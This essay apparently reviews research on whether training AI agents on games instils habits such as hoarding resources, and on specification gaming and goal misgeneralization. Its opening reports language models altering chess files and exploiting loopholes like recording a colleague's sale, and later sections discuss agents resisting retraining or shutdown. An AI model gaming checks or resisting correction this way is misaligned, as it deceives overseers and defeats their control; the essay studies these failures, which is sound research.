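In 2025 researchers reported that some language models told to win at chess altered the game's files instead of winning on the board. Older programs such as AlphaZero had the same goal, but they could not have done this because they could only make chess moves. A language model that can run commands on a computer has many other methods of changing the result, and its training on text about computers lets it predict the effects of some of those methods. Developers who give an agent real work have to allow it a wider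 range of actions than a chess program has, since an agent can't do a purchasing department's work if it can't place orders or move money.

Altering a file is cheating, though, rather than gathering resources, and the example doesn't show whether the models learned to do it from games. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe the earlier chess test as a toy setting and introduce eight broader ones. In one, a model recording sales on the last day of the quarter can meet its quota only by including an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. All the leading models they tested exploited loopholes at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

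They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning, on material that included mathematics and coding problems. The later model in each pair exploited loopholes 32% to 170% more often. This suggests that a model can learn to pursue a target by unintended means without training on zero-sum games. The comparison doesn't show whether such models work out each exploit afresh or have learned a habit of looking for them. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

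### Wanting resources and going after them

Even an agent that is free to act in the world may have little reason to seek resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources on the way.

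Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that in any single decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are more actions, or a series of decisions, he finds that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

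He illustrates the last bias with a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day until she takes one. Suppose there are five prizes and she cares only about which one she gets. The first has a 20% chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits. If she keeps waiting, that chance falls to 75%, then 67%, then 50% when only two prizes are left, and on the last day waiting is pointless. Keeping options open loses its value as the end approaches, just as it does for the chess player with the spare rook.

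Gallow warns that this bias isn't a drive to survive. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which brings her the same choice again if she lives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a Sia with random desires who plans ahead and sticks to her plan will probably pull the trigger. He also notes that "more likely" is a weak claim. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

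Random desires are a poor model of an agent that developers have trained for a purpose. Gallow partly concedes this, granting that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to desire that task than an arbitrary alternative. We know roughly what a purchasing agent is supposed to achieve, and that it needs money and stock to achieve it. We can therefore easily predict that it will gather some resources, but its task also limits how much it needs.

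Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers everything the other does and more, and he proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. If that position improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But real choices rarely look like this. Money spent on beds isn't available for nurses, and neither purchase includes everything the other offers. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is true in this limited sense but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power.

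Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more basic objection to how Turner and colleagues count options. He asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could make an agent safe simply by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about it from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would lead it to avoid shutdown.

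He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. This is a strong reply to Omohundro's example of a robot that cares only about chess. It has less force against a smaller worry about real tasks. A purchasing agent could keep too much in reserve, or drain a budget on the last day of the month, without seeking power over anyone, and its instructions may mention few of the other concerns that would hold a person back.

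One supposed drive is to protect one's current goals from change. Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If he is right, an agent that had come to pursue victory in games would have a reason to protect that goal when developers retrained it for other work. Gallow agrees that agents will tend to keep their desires in many simple decisions. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not neglecting the means to any goal it still has. Even on Omohundro's account, the agent would have to understand that retraining was about to change its goal and have some way to prevent it. A network like AlphaZero's can only choose chess moves, so it has neither this understanding nor any way to prevent the change.

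## The view that game training passes on skills, not habits

Many researchers now train language models on games to improve their reasoning rather than their play. They use games because a game supplies endless hard decisions and a result that a program can check. On this view, the model learns general methods, such as working through cases or estimating odds, and applies them to mathematics or code. A purchasing agent trained this way would plan a hospital's orders more carefully but would be no more inclined to hoard stock or pressure suppliers than any other model.

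Several teams have tested whether skills learned in games transfer to real tasks, but most of them never ask whether the habits transfer too.

### Three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, all two-player games played in text. Kuhn poker is a version of poker with only three cards, in which each player holds one card and can bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players hold wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, value them differently, and offer each other swaps.

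A single model plays both sides, and its prompt specifies which player it is. On each turn, it writes out some reasoning and then a move. A program applies the move, and the model then replies as the other player. The reward comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training algorithm then makes the winner's replies, including their reasoning, more likely and the loser's less likely.

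Some seats are easier to win from than others, since the first player at tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The algorithm therefore keeps a running average of past results, b, for each role in each game. It credits a player with

A = R − b

where R is the result of the game just played. After every game, b moves a twentieth of the way toward the latest result. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win from the first seat then counts for 0.6, and a win from the second for 1.4. Without these separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

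With the baselines in place, game training raised Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from an average of 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks, although the training included no mathematics problems. Six of the benchmarks test mathematics, and two test science and general knowledge. On AMC-23, a set of American mathematics competition problems, the score rose from 42.4 to 61.6. Training the model to copy 25,000 winning games played by a much larger model raised the eight-benchmark average only to 39.7.

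Part of this gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the required form, which has little to do with reasoning. A "Base" model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Before the game training, this one beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. A model that does worse than chance presumably often fails to state a usable move, and badly formatted answers lose marks in mathematics too. Models that could already follow instructions gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and under two for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

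Winning more games wasn't enough to improve reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained the model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of through self-play, it eventually won 62.5% of its games, but its benchmark average fell slightly, to 33.4. They think it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, whereas in self-play such tricks soon stop working because the opponent keeps improving.

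To find out what carried over, they had another model, GPT-4.1, look for recurring patterns in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 mathematics solutions. It found three:

| Pattern | Share of games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognizing regularities | 35% | 45% |

In one poker example, the model holds a jack, the lowest card, and its opponent has bet. It calculates that it will lose two chips if it calls and one if it folds, so it folds. In a mathematics example, it splits an equation into the cases n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and solves each in turn.

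Liu and colleagues call these figures transfer rates, but the figures don't establish transfer. People split mathematics problems into cases whether or not they play poker, so similar percentages don't prove that the method came from the game. The drop from 78% to 28% is more interesting, because few mathematics problems call for an expected value and the model mostly didn't calculate one where it wasn't needed. This fits the view that models take methods from games and use them where they apply. But it concerns a way of calculating, and a model could be just as selective about its methods and still aim only to win.

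### How much of the gain comes from games

When Liu and colleagues rewarded the same base model for correct answers to mathematics problems, its average reached 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 from training on games. Training on games and then mathematics gave 46.5, and the reverse order gave 47.9.

Training on games and then on mathematics is close to the sequence that matters for real work, where developers train a game-trained model further for something else. Game training added 10.5 points by itself but only 0.5 when mathematics training followed, so the two seem to teach much the same thing. The researchers compared only scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to any habits.

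*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger experiment that allows a closer comparison. To get many more games than people could write by hand, the team had GPT-5 invent them inside fixed templates. GPT-5 could decide which moves were legal and who had won, but it could not change the code that assigns the reward. A different model then wrote each game again from its description, and the team rejected any game for which the two versions gave different results. Of 80 proposed games, 26 were kept. Adding the three games from SPIRAL made 29 families, which the team expanded to 336 variants by changing the rules, the size of the game and the notation.

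A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trains by playing against itself for a win-or-loss reward. There are so many game variants that each comes up too rarely for a reliable running average of its own. The researchers therefore set the baseline to the average of two numbers, the mean result of the other four plays of the same game in the current batch and a prediction from the game's rules and size based on earlier batches. If the four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

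Li and colleagues also had the same large model produce reasoning about ordinary problems in logic, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics, and trained other copies of the small model on this reasoning instead. The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks. The middle three columns show alternative forms of training that use the same amount of text, and the last column adds self-play to the training in the column before it.

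| Model | Before training | Non-game reasoning | Three SPIRAL games | GameSmith games | GameSmith games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Imitating the larger model's play added 17.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, while imitating its reasoning on ordinary problems added 15.3, so about 90% of the gain did not require games. Imitating play added 1.7 points more than imitating reasoning on this model, 3.1 more on Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.3 more on GLM-4-9B, but 5.8 fewer on Mistral-Nemo.

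The comparison somewhat disadvantages the games, because 43% of the non-game material was competition mathematics and the researchers kept only solutions that matched a known answer, whereas the games needed no answer key. Qwen3-4B-Base still scored higher in mathematics after training on the games, 45.7 against 40.6. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic in the new games, such as adding up hands of cards or valuing a stock of goods.

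In another comparison, the student copied only the larger model's moves, without the reasoning, and its average fell to 28.8. This suggests that the benefit came from the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the moves were harmful, because a model that learns to answer without thinking first will do badly at mathematics.

Playing to win added another 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.3 and 2.8 on the other models. With the older baseline from SPIRAL, it added only 0.2 on Qwen3-4B-Base and slightly lowered the scores of GLM-4-9B and Mistral-Nemo. Most of GameSmith's improvement therefore came in the first stage, which rewards good imitation rather than winning. A student model might still copy habits along with the reasoning, but developers who want only the reasoning could apparently get most of it without a terminal reward.

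### What the games have in common

GameSmith's average also rose with variety, from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, when the number of games played was held fixed. One likely reason is that a trick from one game often fails in the next, so a model that has to play them all does better with methods that work across games. A completed line wins at tic-tac-toe but loses in Cross-Exception Misère. In Clampdown the winner is the first to capture a set number of pieces, while in some of the poker games the higher card doesn't win.

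But all 336 variants are also zero-sum, and the final reward in each depends only on who won. If training on varied games favours whatever works in all of them, it should favour careful reasoning, but it might equally favour indifference to everything except the result. A defender of the skills view can answer that the prompt always describes a game with an opponent, so the model may learn this indifference only for such prompts.

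In the four negotiation games that GameSmith added, the player whose stock grows more in value wins. Suppose a swap would raise one player's stock by 4 and the other's by 6. Both would be better off, but if the game ended there, the first player would lose, whereas refusing the swap would have earned a draw. A swap that lowered the first player's stock by 1 and the second's by 3 would win the game for the first player, if the second could be persuaded to accept it. Leftover goods count here, unlike captured pieces in chess, but only by comparison with the other side's. A hospital that dealt with its suppliers this way would turn down good contracts because the supplier would gain more.

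The published experiments can't show whether models learn habits of sacrifice or material gain. A mathematics problem has no supplier and no leftover stock, so a model that hoards, a model that spends too freely and a model with neither habit could all get the same score. SPIRAL and GameSmith measured benchmark scores and win rates, and SPIRAL also examined patterns in the written reasoning. Neither gave a trained model a budget to manage or a partner to help, although other researchers have studied cooperation and selfishness after game training.

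SPIRAL came closest to testing character with a game called Truth and Deception, which was not part of the training. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 49.6% of its games, the game-trained model won 84.0%, and a version with ordinary instruction training and no games won 75.5%. The win rate measures skill at the game, not whether the model would deceive anyone outside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a game's design may bias the strategies a model learns, but they treat this as a limit on how widely the model's reasoning will apply.

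### Rules of thumb

Some researchers doubt that a reward for winning teaches general reasoning. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that a model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the value of each. Only the second method helps with mathematics, but a win reinforces both equally. They add that a game's rules stay fixed during play, whereas each step of a mathematical proof changes the problem that remains, so games give little practice in adapting.

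Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and adjust the credit for each game:

A′ = A·φ + 0.2·ψ

A is the credit that SPIRAL would give. The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, based on whether it uses general concepts, has a reusable structure and appeals to principles. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn. Suppose A is 0.6 for a win. If the model relied on a poker rule and its reasoning showed no clear development, both scores are 0 and the win receives no credit. If both scores are 1, the win receives 0.8.

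When φ is 0, a loss also carries no penalty. Oddly, this means the formula penalizes abstract reasoning that happens to lose but not a bad rule of thumb.

With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers out of 30. On AMC-23 its score rose from 50% to 60%. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code, the AMC-23 score instead fell from 50% to 45%, although SPIRAL's inventors had reported a gain of 19 points on that test. The benefits of game training evidently depend a good deal on how researchers run and score the experiment.

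Five human experts also rated how abstract the reasoning was in 50 games, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. SPIRAL, which rewards only winning, therefore made the reasoning more abstract, though less so than Stratagem, which rewards abstraction directly. This weakens the claim that training on wins and losses alone teaches mainly game-specific tricks.

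Abstraction may also help habits carry over to real tasks. Training that removes a game's vocabulary from a model's reasoning could remove the cue that kept a habit inside the game. A model working in a storeroom has no use for a rule about kings and queens, but it could do harm by applying a rule about minimizing threats from the other side. Feng and colleagues tested their models on mathematics, science, code and other games, so they have no evidence either way.

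Their method also relies on what the model writes, and a model may not choose its moves for the reasons it gives. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught language models to play chess. Some models first learned to name the best move and then trained by reinforcement learning. These played the strongest chess, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves. Anyone looking for a habit of sacrifice in a model's explanations would need to know which kind of training it had.

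Chess ability may involve less general reasoning than it appears to. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT has no ability outside chess and is less than a hundredth the size of the language models he compared it with. It found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, while ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter model trained on chess games and writing about chess, found one in 27.9%. Tang concludes that high puzzle scores in such models come largely from pattern matching.

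The abilities Tang tested were also brittle. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from complete games instead of puzzles solved only 2.2% of the puzzles, although it had far fewer positions to learn from. An earlier paper had reported that ChessGPT improved by 45 points when the prompt included an evaluation of the position, but Tang found an improvement of only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. If a skill can fail to carry over from full games to puzzles, we shouldn't assume that a habit learned in chess will carry over to purchasing decisions. However, his models learned by copying moves and text rather than by playing to win, so they may not have formed strong habits in the first place.

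It can also be hard to combine skill at chess with the ability to follow instructions. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) write that networks built only for chess predict moves well but can't respond to written requests, while language models can respond to requests but usually have a weaker grasp of the game. Their system leaves a chess network unchanged and adds a part that reads requests, such as for a certain opening or level of play. Their tests used only instructions about chess, so they don't show whether chess training makes a language model worse at following instructions in general. If it did, a purchasing agent might ignore an order to keep a reserve.

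*ChessArena* (2025), however, reports that models fine-tuned on chess did better on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and that adding chess to a mix of mathematics and coding problems improved scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search-based players, similar to AlphaZero, on board games. For each position, they recorded the player's preferred move, a plausible alternative, and a likely reply, then turned these records into written explanations for training language models. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the explanations raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 and its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, though the gains varied with the model.

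With this method, a language model that does real work could learn the judgements of a network like AlphaZero's, which can only choose moves. The explanations include which moves the expert prefers, and these are the moves that improve its chance of winning. Molfetta and colleagues aimed to teach the student the expert's skill in comparing options, but the student also learns the expert's preferences from the same text.

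### From one video game to the next

Video games offer a different kind of evidence because some agents now play many of them with a single network. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that researchers use the word "general" loosely. DreamerV3, for example, used one training recipe on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate network for each, so no habit could have carried over. Even when an agent uses the same trained weights across games, the survey treats success in an unfamiliar game as a further test.

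Several agents have shown some skill in games they weren't trained on. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In games it had never encountered, it completed up to 52% more tasks, in relative terms, than models trained from scratch. *D2E* (2025) also starts from recordings of desktop games, but aims to help robots. One part of its system infers a player's key presses from video alone, and it was right 63% of the time in Battlefield 6, a shooting game absent from its training.

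*Game-TARS* (2025) presents an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance that controls games through an ordinary keyboard and mouse. People use the same devices for office software, so the agent could in principle use that software too. It did well in unfamiliar browser games, shooting games and a 3D simulator. But to make the agent a general computer user, its developers added examples of coding, research and operating software to its later training. If it can fill in a spreadsheet, we can't tell how much of that ability came from games.

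*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the agent that has gone furthest from its training games. Built by Google DeepMind, it is a version of the language model Gemini fine-tuned on games such as Valheim, No Man's Sky and Satisfactory. It follows conversational requests, talks to the user and plans several steps ahead. Its developers tested it in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, and then in photorealistic scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated on the spot. It could carry out tasks in these scenes too. Its use in actual robots is still a hope.

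The developers found they had to mix non-game data into the training to preserve Gemini's original abilities, including conversation and reasoning. Game training can evidently overwrite a model's earlier abilities. Non-game data might also help keep game habits from spreading, but the developers added it to protect skills and checked only those.

These agents are also unlikely to develop chess-like habits. They learn mostly by imitating people, and they spend much of their play exploring, building and gathering materials rather than competing against an opponent for a final score. But they could develop a habit of collecting. ASKA involves gathering resources, as the training games do, and an agent that has spent thousands of hours chopping wood might keep chopping when nobody needs more. An evaluator who asks for ten logs would therefore need to check whether the agent stops after the tenth,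 as well as whether it has ten.

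## Do agents come to value resources for their own sake?

If an agent keeps chopping wood after it has the ten logs someone requested, it may have come to value wood for its own sake, even if its developers never rewarded it for collecting wood. Similarly, the maze agents collected useless keys, although their only reward was for opening chests.

### A maze with too many keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built the maze game Keys and Chests for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an idea that Matthew Barnett had published in 2019. The agent collects keys by touching them, and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

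The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the agent's score and it made sense to pick up every one. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

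These detours reduce the agent's reward. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.999, so 50 wasted steps lower the value of the next chest from 1 to about 0.95. An agent that chases the inventory display loses every remaining chest.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as learning to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier target because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests, and because the two went together in training. The reward matched exactly what the designers wanted, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended goal.

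It is less clear what the agent was pursuing instead. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current screen, so a reflex such as "go to the nearest key" might look just like a desire for keys. The researchers propose a statistical test for goals. It compares how well an agent's path can be predicted by assuming that it is heading for some goal, or by assuming that it follows a fixed rule for each thing it sees. But they ran this test only on a simple grid, not on Keys and Chests.

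Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to own keys would have avoided chests. This agent still opened them. It had a habit of acquiring keys but not of keeping them, like a chess player who captures every piece on offer but doesn't mind losing pieces.

Another of their experiments complicates the idea that a network "values" something. Like AlphaZero, the agents produced both a choice of action and an estimate of value. In the training levels of CoinRun, a platform game, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right. Its value estimate was highest at the wall, whether or not the coin was there. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it ran on past that point in all 114 cases. A network's value estimate can therefore rise with material while its choices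 depend on something else. This is less likely in AlphaZero, whose search uses the value estimate to choose moves.

A language model can make a similar mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but also picked up a useless key in 17% of its attempts. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may have learned the habit from text about games, without playing any.

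### When the reward pays for the means

Developers often can't specify a correct reward because no simple formula captures what people want from an assistant, so they may train a second network to estimate the reward from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that such estimates mix what people want for its own sake with what they find useful for getting it.

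Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she wants vegetables for their own sake will keep serving them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

The usual way to learn a reward from human preferences is to show people two short clips of behavior, record which they prefer, and fit a reward on the assumption that they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. But people also care about the agent's position at the end of a clip. Someone comparing two chess clips would probably favor the one in which the agent ends up a rook ahead, even if neither contains a win.

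Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value V of the final state, meaning the future reward that a person expects from there, to each clip's total. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and make enough comparisons, the fitted reward equals V plus a constant. The developers have then trained a value function and mistaken it for a reward. Longer clips produce a mixture, which we can write, leaving out a scaling factor and a constant, as

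r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r̂ is the fitted reward, r is the true reward, and β is the degree of confusion between them, from 0 to 1.

Even a small β can do great harm. The paper's example has a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward M. Suppose M is 100 and the agent works in purchasing. It searches for a supplier, negotiates, signs a contract and starts again. It can also keep negotiating indefinitely.

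| State | Average days per round | True reward per day | Fitted reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiating | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Signing | 1 | 100 | 100 |

A full round takes 102 days and earns a true reward of 99, or 0.97 a day. The fitted reward is wrong only about negotiating, which it counts as 5 a day, a twentieth of the reward for signing. Under the fitted reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 a day, which is less than negotiating endlessly. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward therefore never signs anything, and its true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

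The error is easy to make because negotiating is one step from signing and so has almost as much value. If searching has a value of 0, negotiating has a value of about 97 and signing about 99. A β of only 0.05 gives negotiating a fitted reward of about 3.9, which is enough to trap the agent.

According to Marklund and colleagues, such confusion is dangerous when the agent can't often reach the states with high reward and can spend a lot of time in a state that has high value but earns well below the average reward. They prove this only for their three-state example but expect it to apply more widely. They imagine an AI therapist that earns credit whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist may earn more by repeating these short exercises forever than by curing the patient.

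Keys in a maze don't fully meet the second condition, because the agent can pick up each key only once. When the keys run out, only chests are left to pursue. The agent gets stuck pursuing the pictures of keys because it can never reach them. Money is riskier than keys in this respect, since an agent can nearly always try to get more.

A chess agent would meet both conditions if developers rewarded it on every move for being ahead in material. It can win only once per game, but it can stay a queen ahead for many moves, so it would have a reason to delay checkmate. AlphaZero's value estimate is also usually higher when it has extra material, but that estimate only predicts the game's result, and AlphaZero is never rewarded for it.

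Designers can reward progress without teaching an agent to value resources for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues cite a method from 1999 that adds such rewards without changing which policies are best. It rewards changes in a position's value, so an agent that gets a reward for winning a rook loses about the same amount when it loses the rook, and gets nothing for holding it.

### Stuck at the top of a ladder

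Marklund and colleagues' real example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to the paper, completing the level ends the game, but the agent can stand on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. The trained agent climbed there and stayed, because its fitted reward gave credit for being close to success.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the original experiment. The researchers fitted rewards to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, and this was apparently the case for the agent on the ladder. If so, human foresight can't explain why the fitted reward favored the ladder.

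Ibarz and colleagues give a different reason from Marklund and colleagues for why an agent might treat a means as an end. A comparison can show that a clip contains a reward but not exactly when the reward arrives, so the fitted reward may also credit the moments just before it.

The theory fits better where people made the comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalized deaths, although the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Staying alive and hitting the ball are both means to a high score, but rewarding them made the agent too cautious in Montezuma's Revenge and encouraged a pointless sacrifice in the other two games.

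These researchers found lasting exploits only when they froze the fitted reward and trained a new agent on it. When they kept adding comparisons during training, they could use them to penalize each exploit soon after it appeared.

### Finding the situations that expose a habit

The agent in Keys and Chests had never trained in a maze with spare keys, so one remedy is to include some of these mazes in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. But developers may not know which situations would expose a bad habit.

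In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find such situations automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels have spare keys, failing completely on those levels lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01. Imperfect training may never correct a loss that small.

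Minimax regret training uses a second program, the adversary, to look for levels where the agent's regret is high, then trains the agent on them. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with keys to spare, so the adversary should keep choosing those mazes until the hoarding stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its average score is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

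The experiments used three kinds of maze. In two, a mouse looked for cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner in one maze and on a dish in the other. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that could expose hoarding had 10 keys and 3 chests.

Ordinary training needed about 10% of its levels to be revealing ones in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In the dish maze, when revealing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to fix the problem than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

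The results in Keys and Chests were worse, because calculating regret requires the best possible score. One version estimated this as the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Ignoring time, its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the adversary discards a maze that would have exposed the habit. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

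The researchers also tried giving the adversary the true best score, which they found by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests. With that score, the same method still worked well when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. When no levels were revealing, it could succeed only if the adversary could create revealing ones by editing other levels.

Nobody can list every possible plan for running a hospital, so the method needs better estimates before it can be used there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem. One of its test mazes also has a key and a locked door.

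Better estimates of regret would still depend on a correct reward. A purchasing agent that spends its whole budget to meet its target has zero regret if its reward covers only the target. Minimax regret can expose an agent that misses its target because it hoards, but not one that wastes resources the reward leaves out.

### Whether strong chess cures hoarding

Self-play in chess resembles minimax regret training in some ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that their method can be seen as a zero-sum game between the agent and the adversary. A chess opponent likewise gains by steering toward positions the agent handles badly. If the agent values material for its own sake, the opponent can offer it a pawn and attack while it is busy capturing. The agent will also refuse sacrifices that would win.

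A chess opponent is only partly like this adversary, because it tries to lower the agent's score rather than raise its regret. When the researchers had their adversary lower the score instead, about 80% of the levels it kept in the corner maze had unreachable cheese, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels. A chess opponent can't create impossible situations as easily, because it must start from the normal position and play legal moves.

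Self-play removes more hoarding when sacrifices decide games more often. Suppose one game in five offers a sacrifice that raises the chance of winning by 0.15. An agent that always refuses loses three wins per hundred games, and long training should correct this. But if the agent refuses only sacrifices that would raise its chance of winning by less than 0.01, and one game in five offers one, it loses less than 0.2 of a win per hundred games. Training could easily leave that habit in place. Strong play is therefore good evidence against a strong attachment to material, but not against a weak one.

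In rare cases, AlphaZero captured its own queen in won positions. This hints that it lacked even a weak attachment to material, since a slight preference for keeping it should have been enough to save the queen.

Other games may not discourage hoarding. If the side with more resources almost always wins, refusing to give them up rarely hurts an agent's chances of winning.

Even when training on a game corrects hoarding, the correction may not extend to new tasks. One chess agent might learn that material matters only for its effect on the result. If it then managed a storeroom, it would stop ordering once more stock served no purpose. Another might still value material for its own sake but learn many exceptions that apply only to chess positions. Both agents could play chess almost identically, but the second might go back to hoarding when managing a storeroom.

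The maze experiments suggest that an agent can stay attached to a habit even when it sometimes fails. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. Going straight to the corner no longer always worked, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Ordinary training also needed ten times as many levels that distinguished the goal from the habit in one cheese maze as in the other, so we can't easily predict how many sacrifices an agent must see in chess before it stops hoarding resources in other tasks.

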